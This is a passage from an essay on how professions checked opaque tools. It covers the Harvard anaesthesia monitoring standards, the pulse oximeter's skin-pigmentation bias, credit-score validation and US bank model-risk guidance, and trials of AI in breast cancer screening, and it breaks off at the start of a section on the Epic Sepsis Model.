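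Harvard insured itself against malpractice, so one organisation both paid for the accidents and held the records of them. According to *From the Literature*, a short account of the work by Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), the insurer's questions led a committee of anaesthetists to review past claims and incidents. The committee concluded that closer monitoring would have helped to prevent many of them. Some of the common accidents at the time were crude: an anaesthetist put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe and realised too late, a ventilator hose came loose, or the oxygen ran out. Eichhorn recalls that even in the 1980s some practitioners left an unconscious patient on a ventilator while they took a break.

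The Harvard rules of 1985 dealt with these failures. An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep the heart's electrical trace on display. They also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one of several listed methods. The rules required an alarm for disconnected ventilators and an oxygen analyser on every machine. The committee's paper, *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), describes these measures as affordable and achievable in any setting. The committee had expected resistance from colleagues but met none.

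The rules governed the anaesthetist's conduct and did not depend on why the drugs make people unconscious. Eichhorn thinks the profession underrated this focus on conduct at the time and paid too much attention to the new devices. The main aim, he writes, was to replace the old habit of looking round every five minutes or so, writing down the readings and, in some cases, going back to the crossword. The devices gave attentive people an earlier warning.

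The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) used the Harvard text as a template for national standards, which it adopted in October 1986. The standards required qualified staff in the room throughout, and regular checks on the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. The drafters defined "continuous" and "continual" separately to prevent disputes about how often checks were required, and they allowed for cases where an anaesthetist could not comply. The vote passed easily. According to Eichhorn, most American anaesthetists already worked roughly this way, so the standards made common practice the minimum for everyone.

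The society was slower to require new technology. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Some anaesthetists wanted to make it compulsory in 1986, but hospitals were only beginning to buy it, and the committee did not want to require equipment that many members could not get. The 1986 text only "encouraged" its use, and the society made it mandatory in 1989. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* had no such time to adapt, because the court decided after the accident that he should already have had radios.

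Both committees called their rules "standards of care" rather than "guidelines". Eichhorn says this was unprecedented in American health care. He thought it gave every practitioner an obvious reason to comply, because anyone who wilfully ignored the rules and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. He may overstate this a little, as the patient would still have had to prove that the lapse caused the injury. But courts no longer needed rival experts to explain what careful monitoring was. This legal weight has since made the society wary, and Eichhorn thinks it very unlikely to issue another detailed standard of this kind. It now publishes "practice parameters" based on long reviews of the evidence.

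The conditions at Harvard were unusually favourable. The injuries were severe and hard to miss, and investigators could often work out what had happened. Noticing early that a patient lacked oxygen protected against many different causes of injury. A lawyer can similarly rely on one check to catch cited cases that don't exist, but no single check covers an AI summary of a long contract.

### Whether the rules saved lives

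The most direct evidence comes from Eichhorn himself, who in 1989 reviewed about a million operations on healthy or mildly ill patients at the Harvard hospitals. Islam and Auerbach report in their review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, that he found 11 major accidents between 1976 and 1988 caused by anaesthesia alone. He judged eight preventable, because the patient had not been getting enough air or oxygen. Only one accident happened after the rules took effect in mid-1985.

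That looks impressive, but Islam and Auerbach point out that the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation shows why. The dates suggest that about a quarter of the operations took place after the rules came in. If the rules had made no difference at all, and 11 accidents had fallen at random over the whole period, the later part would have contained one or none of them about 20% of the time:

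0.75¹¹ + 11 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.04 + 0.15 ≈ 0.20

Eichhorn cites a later review of more patients in which catastrophic accidents fell more than fivefold. But this is a before-and-after comparison, other things also changed in those years, and Eichhorn was assessing his own reform.

Closed malpractice claims provide a second kind of evidence. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) describes a review by anaesthetists of 1,175 such claims from 17 insurers. The reviewers had enough information to judge 1,097 of them, and thought extra monitoring could have prevented 31.5% of the bad outcomes. The preventable injuries were more severe than the others, typically death, and their settlements and judgments cost 11 times as much. The reviewers thought a pulse oximeter combined with a capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath, could have prevented 93%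 of these injuries.

But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and that knowledge affects judgement. In 1991 Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions in two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. A reviewer who knows that a patient died may similarly find it easy to believe that a monitor would have saved him.

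Eichhorn considers the fall in insurance premiums probably the most significant evidence. Harvard's malpractice insurance for anaesthetists became 33% cheaper in 1989 alone, and premiums for the anaesthesia faculty fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. He points out that insurers don't set premiums out of charity, and their opinion is worth more than most because they have money at stake. But premiums had risen steeply before 1986, and insurers also respond to competition and to changes in the law on damages. Repeating the original comparison would be more informative, because it would show whether anaesthetists' share of payouts fell from 12% towards 3%, in proportion to their numbers.

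Eichhorn doubted that anyone could ever test the whole package in a randomized trial, because no patient would agree to go unmonitored. Researchers in Denmark did test the pulse oximeter. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have one or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often in the patients with oximeters, but those patients had no fewer complications after surgery and were no less likely to die in hospital.

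Islam and Auerbach take this to mean that any benefit may be too small for a feasible trial to detect. That is fair, but a benefit that small could still be worth having. At the Harvard rate of about 11 accidents per million operations, a trial of 20,802 patients would include an average of 0.2 accidents. The Danish patients were a more mixed group and may have been at higher risk, but the trial still could not have shown whether oximeters prevent the disasters that the rules were written for. It was better suited to detecting a reduction in more common complications, and it found none. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, found only a few randomized trials on the subject. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, notes in its summary of their review that the trials were large enough to detect a reduction in complications.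 It adds that they took place in developed countries with high standards of care, and that oximeters might help more elsewhere.

In 2006 Cheney, who had co-written the optimistic claims study of 1989, and his colleagues reported another awkward finding, based on many more years of claims. The proportion of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen between 1975 and 2000, but the fall did not seem to be related to the spread of oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. Once the monitors were in use, breathing problems accounted for a smaller share of the severe cases and heart and circulation problems for a larger one, as one would expect if the monitors worked. But all such figures describe claims, not operations. If patients stopped suing over minor injuries, the proportion of severe claims would rise even if anaesthesia had become safer.

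Other improvements may explain much of the progress. Islam and Auerbach mention better training, greater knowledge and safer drugs. They also cite estimates that general anaesthesia killed about 5,000 Americans a year in the 1970s and about half as many in the 1980s. The lower estimate dates from 1985, before the national standards existed, so deaths had apparently begun to fall without them.

The rules probably prevented some disasters, since they directly addressed the known causes, but nobody has measured how many. Anyone is unlikely to do so now because, as Islam and Auerbach observe, researchers could no longer study patients who went without monitoring once it became the standard of care. A profession that wants to know whether a precaution for AI tools works would do well to compare users who take it with users who don't before making it compulsory. Precautions also have drawbacks.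 In one intensive care study that Islam and Auerbach cite, a monitor alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment. Staff may start to ignore alarms when so many are needless.

### The instrument that misread some patients

The oximeter had a fault of its own, which the anaesthetist could not see on the screen. The device shines red and near-infrared light through the finger. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that lacks it, and the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat comes from the arteries. As Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, the device calculates

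R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) ÷ (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀)

where AC is the pulsing part of the signal, DC is the steady part, and the numbers are wavelengths in nanometres. It then looks up R in a table to find the oxygen saturation, meaning the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

Manufacturers make the table by measuring R in volunteers and matching it to the oxygen in their blood samples. This works for everyone only if R relates to oxygen in the same way in everyone, and Al-Halawani and colleagues explain why it may not. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light and affects the path it takes through tissue. In the early years, almost all the volunteers were probably White.

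In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a short letter that brought the problem to wide attention. They used hospital records in which a patient had an oximeter reading and an arterial blood test within ten minutes of each other. For oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which would reassure most clinicians, they counted how often the blood test showed a true oxygen saturation below 88%.

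| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

In both sets of records, the oximeter missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed them. The method is limited because the researchers knew each patient's race but had not measured skin colour, a patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes, and doctors order arterial blood tests mostly for people who are already ill. A later study of veterans' hospitals, *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, found a similar difference on general wards, and found that an accurate reading was a weaker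 sign that the next would be accurate in Black patients than in White patients.

The warnings had been in print for decades. In 1990, a year after the ASA made oximeters mandatory, Jubran and Tobin reported errors of more than four percentage points in 27% of readings from Black patients on ventilators, against 11% from White patients. They suggested aiming for a reading of 95% in Black patients where 92% would do for White ones. *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) tested 33 young Black men on exercise bicycles while they breathed air that simulated high altitude. *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005) tested three makers' devices on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin while their oxygen was lowered. The devices overestimated oxygen more in those with dark skin, and the error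 grew as oxygen fell. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007) then tested 36 volunteers and included other types of probe.

Little happened, perhaps partly because the errors looked small in the laboratory. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) notes that laboratory studies had found a smaller bias than Sjoding did. Those studies used healthy volunteers, who have good circulation, and poor circulation also makes the readings less accurate. Covid-19 then made oximeter readings a common basis for deciding who needed a hospital bed or more oxygen, when Black patients were dying at higher rates.

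Incident reports were unlikely to expose the fault, because a nurse who reads 94% on the screen and moves on to the next patient doesn't know there is anything to report. Sjoding and colleagues found the pattern because hospitals had a more accurate measurement on file for some of the same patients. The records from the 178 hospitals were already five years old, so anyone with access to them could have made the comparison sooner.

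Official testing rules did not help much. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended that at least two of the volunteers, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin, and a study could have as few as ten volunteers. The main measure of accuracy pooled everybody:

A_rms = √( Σ(reading − true value)² / n )

Typical finger devices had to keep this figure to 3 percentage points or less. In a made-up test on ten people, with the same number of readings from each, the typical error measured this way is 2 points for the eight light-skinned volunteers and 4.5 points for the two dark-skinned ones. The pooled figure is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 4.5²) / 10), or about 2.7, so the device passes, although it would fail badly on the dark-skinned volunteers alone.

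The oximeter was far less opaque than an AI model, since engineers understood the physics and could name the assumption behind its calibration table. That knowledge did not protect patients, because for years regulators did not require enough tests on the people for whom the assumption was most doubtful. But it did help researchers see where to look. Testers of language models have fewer such clues about which groups or tasks to check.

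The episode also shows a weakness in rules that govern only the user's conduct. An anaesthetist who followed the 1989 standard exactly and watched the oximeter continuously would still have seen the wrong number. Following the standard could not correct this error unless somebody tested the instrument on all kinds of patients and shared the results. The rule was still useful, because a reading a few points too high will usually still drop when a breathing tube comes loose.

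Nobody knows how much harm the error has done. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that low oxygen that the oximeter misses is probably more common in Black patients, and that patients with it tend to do worse. But the review found too few comparable studies to say firmly whether the oximeter's errors lead to worse outcomes for Black patients.

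In February 2021, two months after Sjoding's letter, the FDA warned patients and doctors that skin pigmentation and other factors can affect readings. It then commissioned studies and convened expert panels in 2022 and 2024. The 2022 panel agreed that the devices perform differently on dark skin and called for greater accuracy in general. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the agency missed its 2024 target for new draft guidance. The FDA published the draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. The non-binding draft recommends that makers test their devices across the range of skin colours.

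Many of the oximeters in use are older models. According to Undark (2025), the FDA's draft guidance allows makers to submit accuracy data for devices already on the market, which the agency would aim to review within 30 days. Devices that do well could carry a statement on the label and appear on a public list. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that researchers writing in a medical journal called the draft a great step forward but argued that it needs refinement and warned of unintended consequences. At least one large maker, Medtronic, has moved ahead of the final rules and announced FDA clearance for a system designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

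The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA put the final version on a second-tier list for the year starting October 2026, which means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Meanwhile, a hospital can compare its own oximeter readings with the blood tests it already has on file, as Sjoding and colleagues did.

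## Case history from finance: credit scores and bank models

Lenders can check their predictions much as Sjoding's team checked oximeters. A credit score predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the lender usually finds out within a year or two in the ordinary course of business. American lenders have relied on scores with secret formulas for decades, so finance has a longer record than most professions of careful and careless use of an opaque tool.

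### How lenders came to use a secret formula

Loan officers once judged applicants from interviews, references and local reputation. In 1956 an engineer, Bill Fair, and a mathematician, Earl Isaac, founded a company that offered lenders a statistical alternative. The company analyzed a lender's past loans to find which facts on the application form were associated with repayment, and gave each fact a number of points. The lender could read the whole scorecard, and a clerk applied it by adding up an applicant's points and comparing the total with a cut-off.

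In 1989 Fair Isaac, now called FICO, launched a general credit score computed from the files of credit bureaus, which collect records of people's debts and payments. Any lender could buy this score, now known as the FICO score, without supplying data of its own. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, recommended it to lenders in 1995, after which a mortgage lender that wanted to sell its loans had little choice but to use it. FICO publishes the rough weight of each factor, such as 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, but keeps the formula secret.

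Traditional credit scores are opaque mostly because their formulas are trade secrets. The formulas are simple enough for a statistician to follow. Lenders tolerated the secrecy because the scores were quick and cheap, and because they could compare them with what happened to their own loans.

### The legal test for a scoring system

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and soon extended it to cover discrimination on grounds including race and age. Age was difficult to handle because it helps predict repayment. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* and a companion article on the site recount that scoring was still a young science, and that the officials who wrote Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, had to combine fair treatment with sound lending. They let lenders use age as a predictive factor only in a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably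 and statistically sound". Even such a system may not consider race, sex, religion or national origin, as the Federal Reserve told Congress in 2010.

The CFPB's text of Regulation B contains four criteria for such a system:

- The data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period. A scorecard based on a banker's hunches fails, and so does one based on borrowers from a distant decade.
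- The developer must have built the system to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, which include reducing bad debts and operating costs.
- The developer must have used accepted statistical principles and methods, both to build the system and to validate it.
- The lender must revalidate the system periodically and adjust it when it stops predicting well. The rule sets no fixed interval.

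A lender may buy such a system. If it has too little experience of its own to validate the system at the start, it must validate it later, once it has seen how enough of its own loans turned out. A system that fails that validation is no longer statistically sound "for that creditor", though it may still be sound for another bank with different customers.

A lender can meet these criteria without knowing the formula, provided that the seller documents how it built the system. But a lender whose system fails the test may keep using it, with tighter limits on how it considers age. The test is the law's most detailed definition of a sound score, yet it does not cover the scores that lenders use most. BankersOnline points out that credit bureau scores leave age out altogether, so the test does not apply to them.

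### Reasons for a refusal

The Act also entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Regulation B requires the lender to give the main reasons, and saying that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

With a points system, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose that applicants who only just passed averaged 30 points for payment history and 25 for length of credit history, and a refused applicant got 5 and 20. He fell 25 points short on payment history and 5 short on length of history, so payment history comes first on the notice. Credit bureaus send a few reason codes with each score, and a lender can pass these on without knowing the formula. If the notice says an applicant missed payments and he knows he didn't,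 he can ask the bureau to correct its file.

In a complex model, the effect of one fact may depend on all the others, so there are no fixed points to subtract. Lenders can use a second method to estimate which facts mattered most, but the estimate may not match the real reason, a problem that Babic and colleagues described in medicine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and it did not accept a lender's ignorance of its own model as an excuse. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders do not satisfy the law by ticking a box on the agency's sample form when none of the listed reasons is accurate.

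The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. The agency's own *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the one from 2023. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concerns reasons for refusal. A lender with an opaque model therefore still owes accurate reasons in 2026, but it can no longer look to the circulars for the agency's view of how to provide them. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns that courts, state examiners and people suing lenders may already have adopted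 the withdrawn positions.

### Checking a score against the lender's own loans

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that lenders can revalidate a score by calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval. Bankers call this comparison of predictions with later outcomes a back-test.

Suppose a lender buys a score and makes 1,000 loans in a band sold as having a 2% default rate. It should expect about 20 defaults and sees 50. If defaults are independent of one another, the number should vary around 20 with a standard deviation of

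√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

The lender has 30 more defaults than expected, which is nearly seven standard deviations, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The true default rate in the band is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%.

The lender cannot yet tell from this whether the score still ranks people correctly. To find out, it needs to look at the other bands too. Suppose it made 1,000 loans in each of four bands.

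| Default rate as sold | Defaults expected | Defaults seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 27 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 |
| 4% | 40 | 95 |
| 8% | 80 | 181 |

Borrowers in every band defaulted much more often than the seller promised, but the bands kept their order. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Here the figure is about 0.70 for both the expected and the observed defaults, so the score ranks borrowers as well as the seller promised. If the lender had seen about 50 defaults in every band, the measure would have been close to 0.5 and the score would have been useless to it.

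When only the level is off, the lender can keep the score and change what it reads into it. The odds of default in the 2% band were supposed to be 20 to 980 and turned out to be 50 to 950, which is 2.58 times as high:

(50 / 950) ÷ (20 / 980) ≈ 2.58

Multiplying the odds in the other bands by the same number gives default rates of 2.5%, 9.7% and 18.3%. The lender saw 2.7%, 9.5% and 18.1%, so one correction fits all four bands.

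The lender then has to change its lending, which it can do without the formula. If it loses 60% of each loan that defaults, the expected loss in the 2% band has risen from 1.2% of the amount lent to 3%. It can charge more, lend less to each borrower, set aside larger reserves or raise the cut-off score. A lender that wants no group of borrowers with a default rate above 2% would now have to refuse all four bands, including the one sold as 1%.

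The calculation assumes that defaults are independent, but a factory closure or a recession hits many borrowers at once. With a correlation of only 0.01 between loans, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to about 14.7, so 30 extra defaults is only about two standard deviations. The lender still has to deal with the losses, but it has weaker grounds for blaming the score, and it should compare loans made in different years and places before making the correction permanent.

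It also sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. If the score wrongly rejects good borrowers, no defaults will reveal the mistake.

### What supervisors expect of banks

Back-testing was already common in April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models. The guidance, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covered models ranging from credit scores to estimates of trading losses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge them, and review each model at least once a year. Validation had three parts: assessing whether the design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

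SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but banks had good reason to treat it as binding. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies kept the three parts of validation but dropped the annual review and let each bank decide the timing. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

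The passage on bought-in models comes close to describing the position of anyone who uses an AI tool at work. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is the text of SR 26-2, the agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology it would have had if it had built the model itself. They still apply the same principles to such models. Sound practice, in their view, is for the bank to:

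- understand the model's design, the data behind it and its performance;
- validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders;
- monitor it and compare its outputs with outcomes, to see whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose;
- use the results to support any adjustment to the outputs;
- document and justify any changes made to suit its own business.

It can be hard for a bank to understand a model's design if it never receives the method. When evaluating a model's theory is impractical, the agencies let the bank compare the model with others or use measures of interpretability instead. The 2011 text also called for sellers to provide test results and disclose their models' limitations, and for banks to plan for losing a vendor. The 2026 passage omits both points, so a bank has less to cite when a vendor refuses to answer questions.

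The new guidance is also not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they may still act against a bank whose poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. This resembles an ordinary duty of care more than a rulebook, because a bank can ignore the text but remains responsible for the consequences of managing its models poorly.

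Finance has some advantages over other professions. Supervisors can ask a bank for its model inventory and validation reports, and a 1962 law lets them examine some of banks' service providers. No one has comparable powers over a law firm's use of a chatbot. But examiners' findings are confidential, so when examiners discover that a vendor's model fails at one bank, other customers using the model may not hear of it.

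### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies excluded both because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls under their own governance. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but none appeared in the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list by 2 December.

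On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", a term that comes from a recent executive order and means AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits (OCC, 2026). Examiners may judge risk more by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that helps staff draft internal documents.

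The OCC's framework for banks' use of super intelligence has sixteen components, covering areas such as testing, vendors and human review. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document, before deployment and after any material change, what a system is for and what it may do. It may also monitor rare but serious failures as well as average performance. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework does give banks a good idea of what an examiner is likely to ask.

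State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

Federal regulators are also rewriting their guidance on outside suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that, according to the regulators, the firms running banks' core systems sometimes provide little transparency. The proposed guidance on suppliers is open for comment until 16 December 2026, and it too would be non-binding.

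### Defaults before and during the 2008 crisis

Lenders had scores, outcome data and the OCC's 1997 guidance on scoring models well before 2008, and many still made disastrous loans. Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, in a 2011 paper. They found that the quality of new loans had fallen for six years in a row before the crisis, after adjusting for borrowers' scores, loan terms and the state of the economy. Rising house prices hid much of the decline, and the back-test looked fine until prices stopped rising, because a borrower who could not pay could sell the house or refinance.

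Lenders' behaviour also changed what a score meant. In 2015, Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig showed that a model fitted to mortgages from the late 1990s predicted too few defaults in later years, when lenders sold many more of their loans to investors. Investors looked mainly at the score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to find out anything else, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. A borrower in 2006 had therefore been through different checks from a borrower with the same score in 1998.

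In 2010, Benjamin Keys and colleagues reported that among loans with little paperwork, borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. Their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. A score of 620 was a common minimum for loans that investors would buy, and Keys and colleagues attributed the higher default rate to how easily lenders could sell loans above that line. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this in 2014 and attributed the jump to lenders' rules about when to look more closely at an applicant. Under both explanations, lenders checked less carefully once the score was high enough. A profession that adopts an AI tool could easily do the same, and the tool's past record would then overstate how well it will perform.

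The lenders who could most easily have noticed the trouble had often passed the losses on to someone else. People who hold outcome data are much more likely to act on them when they also bear the losses from mistakes.

### Unequal effects on groups

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring affected different groups. For its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), the Federal Reserve matched the credit records of about 300,000 people with Social Security data on race and other characteristics. It also built its own scoring model to study alongside two commercial scores. Its economists could see every variable in this model and test the effect of removing one.

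They concluded that scores predicted repayment well in every group and that the scores' inputs were not simply stand-ins for race. But average scores differed greatly between groups. On a scale that ranks everyone from 0 to 100, one commercial score averaged 54 for non-Hispanic White people, 38 for Hispanic people and 26 for Black people. Black borrowers also fell behind on payments somewhat more often than White borrowers with the same score, so on average the scores did not understate how likely Black borrowers were to repay. The study later appeared in a journal as *Credit Scoring and Its Effects on the Availability and Affordability of Credit*, with a commentary by Calvin Bradford criticising its flaws.

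A credit score can be right about a group on average and still be poor at telling its members apart. In 2021, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that scores were less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, largely because their credit files contained less information. They estimated that equally precise scores for everyone would remove about half the gap in approval rates. A more complex model may not help much. In 2022, Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning predicted mortgage defaults better than a traditional model, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change.

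Most lenders can't easily run such checks themselves. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally stops them from asking applicants about race. The restriction prevents one kind of discrimination, but it makes another harder to detect because lenders have to guess applicants' race from their names and addresses.

For almost half a century, the "effects test" gave lenders a legal reason to avoid neutral-looking practices that harmed one group disproportionately. Such a practice could be unlawful if it lacked adequate justification. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the test to a 1977 version of Regulation B. The test suited opaque scores because an applicant could use it without showing how the formula worked or what anyone had intended. The CFPB's April 2026 rule, in force since 21 July, removed the test from the regulation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant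 Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already stopped using it in supervision and enforcement, and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that the challengers include both advocacy groups and private companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models. Lenders have less reason to pay for such outside testing if unequal results no longer carry a legal risk.

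## Trials and outside validation of clinical algorithms

A lender's back-test can show that a score predicts defaults, but not that the lender makes better decisions with it. Medical researchers can test whether a tool improves decisions by running a randomized trial, which randomly assigns patients to care with or without the tool. Few AI tools have been tested this way. For most, the best evidence a hospital can hope for is external validation, in which researchers measure a tool's accuracy on patients who weren't in the data its developers used.

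### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped them spot cancers, and they did not need to know how it arrived at a score.

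The main question was whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, and the top of the interval was just below the resulting limit of 1.20, so they could call AI support no worse. But the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

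Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that radiologists detected at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. False alarms were equally common in both groups.

The sensitivity figure is easy to over-read, because it can rise in two ways. If D is the number of cancers detected at screening and I the number of interval cancers,

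sensitivity = D / (D + I)

The published rates imply about 338 detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, and about 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers detected were presumably dangerous ones that radiologists caught early, but others may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the patient. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more often harmless. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were harmless.

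Even with that doubt, a clinic has good reason to use the software as the Swedish radiologists did. Screening with the software did not miss more cancers than double reading by a margin the researchers considered important, and in the trial's interim analysis it cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial also tested radiologists and software together, as both London and his critics recommend.

The trial tested Transpara 1.7, so its evidence applies most directly to that version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Because the top score also determines which women get a second radiologist, even an update that appears to be an improvement changes the procedure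 that the trial tested.

Moving a tool to a new place can matter as much as updating it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past cases from five British screening services. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Both figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so more later cancers counted as missed. The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the cut-off above which the AI flags a mammogram. A silent trial run like this costs far less than a randomized trial and can reveal a bad cut-off before any patient depends on it.

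### How outsiders tested the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, and by 2021 more than half of American hospitals and health systems used it. In 2018 the company released a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals started using the model, although its formula was proprietary and outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

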